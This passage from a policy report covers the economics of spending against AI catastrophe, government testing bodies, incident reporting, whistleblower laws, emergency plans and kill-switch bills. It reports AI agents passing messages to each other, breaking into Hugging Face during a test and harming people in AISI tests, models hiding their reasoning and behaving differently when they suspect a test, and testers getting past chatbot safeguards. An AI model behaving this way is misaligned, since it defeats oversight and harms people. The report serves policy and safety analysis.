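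The severe case is also the easiest part of a request to abuse. If the figures for the first attack stay the same, the team breaks even when the severe attack has a yearly chance of 0.3 per cent, or about once in 330 years. The example assumes once in 200 years, and records of AI incidents are too short to show which rate is closer to the truth. The team might also be worse at stopping the severe attack, and if it removed only a tenth of that loss, the total saving would be £35 million and the request would fail again. An honest request gives the result with and without the severe case, explains why the measure should work against both attacks, and checks that the 2 per cent doesn't already include the attacks that spread.

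### Shulman and Thornley on catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley's chapter, first released in 2023 and since updated, applies the US government's ordinary cost-benefit test to spending on preventing global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They ask whether the spending is worthwhile for Americans alive today. They avoid the argument, common among advocates, that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, because many people reject its premise and because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk.

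The calculation starts with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent of an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of at least 17 per cent, or about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. On these figures, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

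The proposed measures include prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring, arms control and AI safety research. Shulman and Thornley expect them to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their cautious calculation has three parts:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so the reduction saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
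- At $7 million per life, the low end of the US transport department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The department bases its values on what people will pay, or give up in wages, for small reductions in their own risk of death.
- The benefits arrive later than the costs, so Shulman and Thornley discount them by 7 per cent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

The measures comfortably pass a cost-benefit test. They pass even if future generations are given no weight, because about 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Under the assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

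The weakest part of the argument is the estimated reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points by imagining many versions of the coming decade and suggesting that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. They call this a low bar and acknowledge that a full defence would need more space. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so a reduction of only 0.1 points would leave a thin margin.

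The result is also mostly about pandemics. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of an itemised total of about $320 billion. The AI spending could be the best value in the package, since AI makes up more than half of Ord's estimated risk. On the cautious figures, $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000, but the chapter doesn't estimate what the AI spending would achieve by itself. The pandemic spending has firmer support because Shulman and Thornley can also justify it by the cost of another Covid-19, while AI has no comparable disaster on record.

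Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund every measure against catastrophe that passes the test, but measures that pass individually may not all be worth funding together. Each one leaves taxpayers with less money, so paying for the next is a greater burden.

### Jones on spending against AI risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers AI alone and arrives at far larger sums. Jones, a Stanford economist, starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent and led the United States to give up nearly 4 per cent of its GDP. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

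In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. If the person spends x, the risk is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes that share. Each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The person should keep spending until the next dollar would be worth more to them as consumption than as added safety.

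In the main case, the risk is 1 per cent, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. With the modest weight Jones gives them, the best level of spending rises to 29.5 per cent of GDP. If the initial risk is only 0.5 per cent, the best level falls to 8.3 per cent.

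Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including an extinction risk of anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent. The average optimal spending was 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent of the runs. However, in 33.1 per cent of the runs the best amount was nothing at all. Roughly, spending is worthwhile only when:

ξ × T × W > 1

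In this condition, ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is the value of avoiding the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending is a fifth as effective, the product falls to 0.6 and the best budget is zero. The best budget is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1 per cent.

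A column in the newspaper DT Next fairly described the estimates of extinction risk as "guesstimates", but the figures for the effectiveness of safety spending are even less certain. Nobody has measured how spending a year's GDP would change the risk of extinction. The percentages from the simulations depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean that there is a 65 per cent chance that large spending is right. They do suggest that it would be valuable to find out early and cheaply whether safety spending works.

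The size of the model's figure is another difficulty. For the United States, 8.1 per cent of GDP is about $2.3 trillion a year, while Shulman and Thornley put spending against catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year. Even if that spending has since grown a hundredfold, researchers could not soon make good use of the extra money. The Covid-19 comparison partly answers this, because most of the "spending" on Covid-19 was lost economic activity, and slower AI development might count in the same way. But Jones concedes that there is little reason to think the response to Covid-19 was the right size. The model is better evidence that current spending is too low than it is for any particular budget, and it can't show whether a £40 million monitoring team is worth having.

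*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that cost-benefit analysis fails when the possible harm is total and permanent, because an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. That may be a reason to avoid an activity that could end in ruin, but it is little help to a ministry choosing between two measures against extinction, since both would have infinite value. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that a higher risk of extinction makes people discount the future more heavily. This makes long-term investments less attractive, including those in preventing extinction, so a society in greater danger may have a weaker incentive to protect itself.

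Rose-Ackerman, in *The Limits of Cost/Benefit Analysis When Disasters Loom*, objects that the method treats all costs and benefits equally, while disaster policy also involves choices about who pays. She wants governments to ask the public about those choices. For the monitoring team, officials would have to decide whether taxpayers, the payments company or its customers should pay the £40 million, and the answer would be the same whether the saving was £25 million or £50 million.

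## Government measures for noticing danger early

The first signs of the trouble that led to the Hugging Face break-in appeared inside OpenAI in May 2026, about two months before anyone outside the company knew of them. A government that wants to see such signs in time can test models itself, collect reports of incidents and near misses, protect employees who warn of danger, and find out what computing power and unreleased models companies have.

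### Public testing bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the science department, tests frontier models, often before their release. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on agreements with developers. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, nearly two years' funding at the 2025 rate (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The same package included a biosecurity laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products AISI has to judge, will support the laboratory with up to £200 million of credits for using their models.

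The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, NIST. It also tests models by agreement, but with far less money. Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. CAISI's position is also less secure. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months, leaving the head of NIST temporarily in charge, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had just advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. Without such a law, an administration can rename, shrink or close the centre. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) refers to an American partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super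 Intelligence, which may be CAISI's new name.

Testing can reveal that a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a network, or that its safeguards are easy to bypass. Testers need access well before release, a version of the model with its safeguards removed, plenty of computing power, and colleagues who know about weapons and hacking. Even then, a test can't prove that a model is harmless, because a better prompt or tool might have succeeded where the testers failed.

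Testers also need to understand what a model is doing, and this is getting harder. Many rely on the reasoning it writes out as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected. A good test result is also weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. In 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

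Tests can also cause the kind of emergency they are meant to prevent. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anyone lobbying for a new testing body should therefore also ask for a security budget.

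### The GAO's tests of four chatbots

Governments can do some testing without special access. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to find out how malicious people could exploit publicly available AI products. All four chatbots produced feasible plans for attacks on crowds or the electricity grid in less than 12 hours. The GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) notes that the information was not new, but that the chatbots assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months. In every case, safeguards responded but the investigators got past them.

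One attack plan per chatbot shows that the safeguards can fail, but not how often they fail or how many people could carry out such a plan. The GAO checked the plans with experts and site visits and found some errors, such as misplaced roads.

*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reported that Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, promised an early hearing on AI risks. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system but said it could not verify the GAO's findings. Google replied that the GAO had tested earlier models, which is a fair complaint about the timing, since the report came out in November, months after the tests. Covert testing is still a useful check on companies' claims about their safeguards because the companies can't prepare for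 it, but it only works on products the public can access.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided a crash. Their airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

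The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of that failure. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew voluntarily report mistakes and hazards. The reports have gone to NASA since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the regulator that could suspend their licences. Analysts with aviation experience read the reports, remove the names, and alert whoever can fix an urgent hazard. NASA shares the lessons with crews through a public database and a newsletter. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

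AI developers in 2026 were in much the same position as the airlines in 1974. OpenAI saw its agents passing messages in May, Anthropic later found cases of unauthorised access going back to April, and AISI had its own incident. If one of them had circulated a short, anonymous warning, the others might have checked their tests sooner.

A system for AI would have to settle four matters:

- **Who reports.** Developers are the obvious source, but employers that run agents and companies that rent out computing power should report too. So should victims, since Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI did.
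- **What counts.** A rule that covers only serious harm would have missed the events of May. It is better to list specific events, such as an agent gaining access that nobody granted, or staff discovering that a monitor was switched off.
- **Who analyses the reports.** The analysts need enough technical skill to recognise the same fault in two different companies. Companies will probably be franker if the analysts don't also decide on penalties.
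- **What goes back to operators.** Urgent warnings should arrive within days, with the reporter's name removed, and a slower review can look for patterns.

Of these measures, reading incident reports is the easiest to neglect. Several laws set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, but a report doesn't protect anyone if officials don't read it.

The aviation model won't transfer perfectly to AI. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which company filed an anonymous report. A pilot usually knows about a near miss at once, whereas an AI near miss may go unnoticed in thousands of unread transcripts. Lawyers will also worry that a candid report could become evidence in a lawsuit, especially after California sued OpenAI partly over incidents the company allegedly didn't disclose. A sensible compromise would protect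 companies that promptly report a near miss, but not those that cause damage or hide it. Officials also shouldn't treat the number of reports as a measure of danger, because a careful company may report more than a careless one.

In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026), the UK Cabinet Office said ministers would consider how organisations should identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government has yet to work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and the operators who would do the reporting, so this is a good moment to lobby on them.

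### Protected channels for employees

Reporting systems depend on managers choosing to report. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing because they wanted to keep releases on schedule. A protected channel lets employees whose warnings are dismissed go to the government without losing their jobs or savings. The government can then learn about ignored warnings, missing safeguards and misleading public statements, but only if someone inside the company has noticed them.

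Speaking up can cost employees a lot of money. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law would have offered little help. US protection for private-sector employees generally covers only particular kinds of lawbreaking, and many dangerous AI practices are legal. British law is broader because it can protect a worker who reasonably believes that somebody's health or safety is in danger.

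Congress had three proposals on AI whistleblowers before it in August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to the country's security or to people's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended it to contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower rules. The defence bill offered the best route because Congress treats it as essential. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

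California's SB 53 already protects employees who warn of danger, but the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who had predicted the Hugging Face break-in exactly would probably not have qualified, because only a handful of datasets were stolen. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments also narrowed who is covered. The law now concentrates on staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, although an ordinary engineer may be the first to notice that a monitor is off.

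Even a good whistleblower law can fail in practice. Employers can give another reason for a dismissal, and retaliation is hard to prove. The person who receives the warning may not understand it or may have no authority to act. The law needs to name an office with technical staff to receive warnings. This would also help the alarmed employees in Wasil and colleagues' scenario, who didn't know whom to call.

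### Computing power and unreleased models

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to monitor than research ideas. If developers and the companies that rent out chips had to report very large training runs, officials would know roughly who might soon have a much more capable model, and could arrange to test it. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

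A fixed threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a model that once needed 10²⁶ calculations needs only about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and its developer no longer has to report it. Governments also learn little from counting chips about what people do with a model after training. The July break-in happened during a test, so a list of training runs would not have revealed it.

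Officials therefore also need to know about models that companies use only internally. AISI's paper on best practice says that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. OpenAI announced in September that it would not release its newest model at the time, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. A rule that requires testing at release would never apply to a model like that, even if the company's staff kept using it every day. Companies could regularly file a short report listing their most capable internal models, the models' results in dangerous-capability tests, what they can access, and how they are monitored.

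A company may not be honest in such a return, so officials need a way to check it, such as inspections or technical records that are hard to falsify. They also have to protect what they collect. A government file on every unreleased model would be valuable to foreign spies, which is a reason to ask for summaries and leave the model weights with the companies.

### Voluntary or compulsory access

Voluntary access can be arranged faster than access required by law. AISI has spent three years testing models without waiting for Parliament to give it powers. It says it wants to develop good practice with developers, which could later become formal standards, rather than impose requirements on them. This makes sense while the tests keep changing, because a law that prescribes a particular test may still require it when it no longer suits newer models. Willing companies can also offer more than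 a law would require. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, and that OpenAI matched the promise.

The same episode shows the weakness of relying on goodwill. Elon Musk, who runs Grok's developer, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay in which Anthropic made its promise, but they didn't announce similar commitments. The White House accord signed that month is also voluntary. A company can narrow the access it offers when a rival catches up or when evaluators find something embarrassing, which is when the public most needs the evaluators to stay. Compulsory access covers reluctant companies too, so cooperative ones don't bear the burden alone.

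Governments should probably compel companies to disclose basic facts and negotiate the more experimental testing. Companies should have to tell the government which highly capable models they have, and what serious incidents and near misses have occurred. Testers can agree the details of each evaluation with the developer, with a legal power to demand access if it refuses. Using that power would require qualified people. California took a step towards supplying them in September, when it set up frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors.

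Federal efforts to compel AI companies have made less progress. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a proposal for the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other safety bills. One was Senator Mark Warner's, and *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that he will keep trying. Senate negotiators have also discussed a power to block unsafe models, but their draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on the final wording, campaigners who support the bill to gain that power could lose California's whistleblower protections.

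## Government emergency plans and powers

An official who receives a credible warning about an AI system may have only hours to act on it. A usable emergency plan settles eight matters beforehand:

1. What counts as an AI emergency.
2. What evidence sets the plan in motion, and who judges that evidence.
3. Which minister and which department lead.
4. What the government can order by law, and what it can only request.
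5. Whom to call at each frontier developer and cloud provider, at any hour, and whether that person can switch anything off.
6. Who speaks to the public.
7. Whom to call in other countries.
8. Who investigates afterwards, and which company records they may see.

The contact list is probably the cheapest item, and it could have helped in July 2026. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to link the break-in to its own tests. An official with a contact at each frontier developer could have asked all of them to check their logs on the first afternoon.

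Public communication is harder because the first explanation of an incident is often wrong, as early reports about the agents' motive were in July. A spokesperson can avoid this mistake by first telling people what to do, such as changing a password, and explaining the cause later.

### Why loss of control is hard to plan for

Emergency planners have no measure for loss of control of AI comparable to the river height that flood planners can use. In a RAND report published a year before the Hugging Face break-in, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies' published safety frameworks also take different approaches to escalation. Researchers don't agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control, how safeguards would interact with those abilities, or which warning signs are best.

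Many existing thresholds describe models rather than events. In July 2025, for example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. It covers hacking, biological threats and loss of control. Developers can use such thresholds to decide when a model needs more safeguards, but a duty officer would still need another way to judge whether an incident is an emergency.

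The threshold for starting an emergency plan can easily be too low or too high. If the plan starts whenever an agent exceeds its permissions, officials will get constant alarms. California alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI alone. If the plan starts only after deaths or large losses, the system may already have copied itself elsewhere.

A scale with several steps would work better:

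- If an agent gets round a limit inside its developer's own network, the developer calls the government within a day.
- If an agent enters somebody else's network, officials and the developer meet within the hour.
- If an agent copies its own weights or defeats an attempt to shut it down, ministers can use emergency powers.

On this scale, the messages that OpenAI's agents left one another in May would have led to a phone call. The July intrusion would have led to a meeting, but only after somebody had noticed and traced it. Somani and colleagues point out that detection still depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders.

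Containment is also uncertain. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, especially if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. In the July incident, Hugging Face's staff removed the intruding agents by fairly ordinary means, but those agents were looking for clues about a test. A system trying to stay running would be much harder to remove, and planners can learn little about that case from the incident.

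### China and Australia

China has gone furthest in its stated plans. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that need monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should establish early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

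The September 2025 guidance from TC260, the standards committee, contains the practical detail. According to Zhang and colleagues, it sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, among many other incidents. Under its four phases, companies that provide generative AI should invest in preparations, automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly in an emergency, and assess their response afterwards.

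The severity levels give officials and companies a common way to describe how bad an incident is, which is part of what Somani and colleagues found missing. But the ten categories come from an existing national standard for cybersecurity incidents. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's current measures mainly address harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. China's bigger advantage may be its general emergency system, which has had clear responsibilities and ways to mobilise resources quickly since the early 2000s.

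In Australia, the National AI Plan of December 2025 committed the government to handling AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. That framework gives each type of hazard a lead minister, a coordinating department and a national plan, but AI incidents don't fit neatly into any of the existing types. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) argues that AI incidents should be a separate category with their own plan.

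Without a plan for AI emergencies, Australian officials would probably treat one as a cyber incident, with the cybersecurity minister leading and the Department of Home Affairs coordinating. Australia defines a cyber incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that helps somebody make a biological weapon affects none of these, so the cyber plan would involve the wrong people. The article also recommends that the government agree in advance on possible responses, such as restricting access to a model, returning a service to an earlier version or isolating affected systems. Officials would need to know who can authorise each response and which essential services it would disrupt. The article further recommends a review of Australia's critical infrastructure law because the law doesn't treat frontier AI computing as a distinct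 source of risk.

A drawback of a separate AI category is that officials may not know at first that AI is involved. An AI-assisted outbreak will look like any other to the first doctor who sees it. An AI plan will therefore be more useful if the health or cyber minister can draw on its contacts and technical advice without first handing over the lead.

### The United Kingdom

British officials are still writing their plan. Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October, in the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government was taking "the first steps" towards deciding how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office explained the same day that a major incident involving agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to respond to, so it would require new expertise.

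The statement gives no date for finishing the plan and doesn't say who would lead the response. The Cabinet Office is working on the plan with the National Cyber Security Centre, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, runs the wider programme. Somebody lobbying a British minister could usefully ask which of these five bodies would be in charge during an emergency, and when the plan will be ready.

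### The United States

The federal government has instructions to prepare for AI incidents but no overall plan. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST, the standards agency, help add AI to the standards and frameworks that incident-response teams use, and that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, revise its response playbooks to cover AI systems. These changes are sensible, but they treat an AI emergency as a type of cyber incident, an approach The Strategist warns Australia against.

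The Future Society, a nonprofit that works with federal officials on emergency preparedness, notes that there is no federal plan for what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but the organisation points out that reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it.

A bipartisan bill would address the last item on the list, the investigation. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported on the proposal on 18 November, after a series of technology outages. Lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. The United States had a similar board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in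 January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into phone companies. An administration would find it harder to get rid of a board that Congress established by law. Campaigners should also check whether the new board could compel companies to hand over documents, which the old one could not. Like the whistleblower bills, this one will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

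### The House "kill switch" bill

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Campaigners can support these two measures separately.

The bill would apply to a system if its training used more than $100 million of computing, at cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The department would have to update these definitions every year.

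Four kinds of event could lead to an order:

- Somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

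The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, so the company might only have to suspend some accounts. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check, by inspection if necessary, and report to Congress. The main deadlines are:

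| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 days after the company learns of an incident | The company reports it to the department |
| 48 hours after an order | The company may ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force |
| 5 days after that request | The department decides, and silence counts as a refusal |
| 60 days after an order | The company may ask a federal appeals court to review it |

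The trigger has the problem that Somani and colleagues identified, and is both too broad and too narrow. The definition of loss of control could cover a customer-service agent that chases good ratings instead of solving people's problems. Yet the bill would probably have missed the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the bill excludes "structured testing" and covers only systems that companies offer to others, whereas the break-in began in a test of an unreleased model. Timing may explain the gap, since the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

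The reporting deadline is also long. The agents were inside Hugging Face for a weekend, but a company could wait more than two weeks before telling the department about a similar incident. California's SB 53 requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. This would be a serious threat to a company that earned $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company with more than $7.3 billion in annual revenue from its system would take in more each day than the maximum penalty. The Attorney General could still ask a court to intervene.

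In late November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. It may have better prospects in the next House, where Democrats will have the majority and Lieu will be their fourth-ranking leader. On 2 December, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws.

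### Should governments have shutdown powers?

A company that has lost control of its AI system has reasons to hesitate before switching it off, because doing so costs revenue and amounts to a public admission of failure. The company may also lack a working off switch. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, noted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law guarantees one.

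British politicians have made similar proposals through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, proposed by the Labour MP, would give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. The test for using these powers would be a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones called such powers a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

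The government rejected the idea of a kill switch in September, when the Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarised a BBC report, the Cabinet Office reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people abroad could still use or develop it. This is a good argument against relying on a ban on access. It is a weaker argument against a power over British data centres, because an order to shut one down would stop whatever was running there, wherever the developer was based, although no government's order would reach every copy of an open-weight model.

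Error is a serious risk, as the United States showed in June 2026, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find and exploit security weaknesses. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. It had in effect used a power designed for something else to shut down two models, which also weakens the claim that governments have no way to do so.

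Even a well-run system would produce many false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that shutting down a popular model for a day costs £200 million in lost work and would prevent a £10 billion disaster if the danger is real. The shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of real danger is above 2 per cent, but at 2 per cent, 49 of every 50 shutdowns would be unnecessary. If slowing the model down for six hours cost £10 million and gave the same protection, it would be worthwhile at any chance above one in 1,000. This is a reason to begin with limited measures, end them quickly and decide in advance who bears the cost.

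Shutdowns can also cause emergencies. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the problem of how businesses that depend on a model would keep operating. The House bill partly addresses this. It requires the department, when it writes the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and measures such as moving users to a backup or an earlier version. Sobel's option of closing a whole data centre is much less targeted, since the same building might run a hospital's records.

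Misuse is harder to quantify. A minister could threaten a company over its politics, or close a service that embarrassed the government. The House bill's main safeguards are proportionality, the report to Congress and the court review, but orders have no expiry date and the court has no deadline. Campaigners who support the power could ask for orders to lapse after a few days unless a judge extends them.

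A milder British proposal has raised the same worry. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The details are to follow in secondary legislation after consultation. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objected that the government would gain very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

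Delay limits what a government can achieve by ordering a shutdown. AI agents can do damage within hours, while officials have to hear about the incident, understand it, consult one another and write an order. The developer's own staff will nearly always be faster. Requiring developers to have a working off switch, and staff with permission to use it, therefore looks more valuable than giving the government power to order a shutdown, and it carries less risk of abuse. The government power is still worth having in case a company refuses to act.

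### When the system is in another country

A British or Australian minister will often face a system that a foreign company runs on computers abroad. The minister can then only ask for help, so it matters whom they can reach. Britain's access to advanced models already depends on diplomacy. Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and US officials, including at a royal gathering in Scotland, to keep AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models.

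In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that countries will agree on much before a crisis. The United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China can't accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. A crisis could briefly weaken this resistance. Governments that had prepared would then shape the new rules, which the others would have to accept.

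The paper's evidence comes from past crises. The Chernobyl disaster led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis produced the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. After the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks, governments strengthened their national cyber authorities. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that reform after a crisis works best when it can build on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring.

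They recommend preparing several things in advance:

- treaty texts that governments can adopt quickly, including "red lines" for unacceptable risks
- a formal role in emergencies for AI safety and security institutes, with the money to perform it
- agreed conditions for emergency decisions, subject to democratic accountability
- technical tools such as shutdown protocols and ways to distribute repairs
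- private lines of communication between governments and between experts, like the "red phones" of the Cold War

A few famous crises can't show how often a crisis fails to bring about change. Covid-19, which the paper treats as a warning, was an enormous shock, and the response was still disjointed. Drafting a treaty in advance also wouldn't remove China's objection to inspectors, and after an AI disaster each side might suspect the other of causing it.

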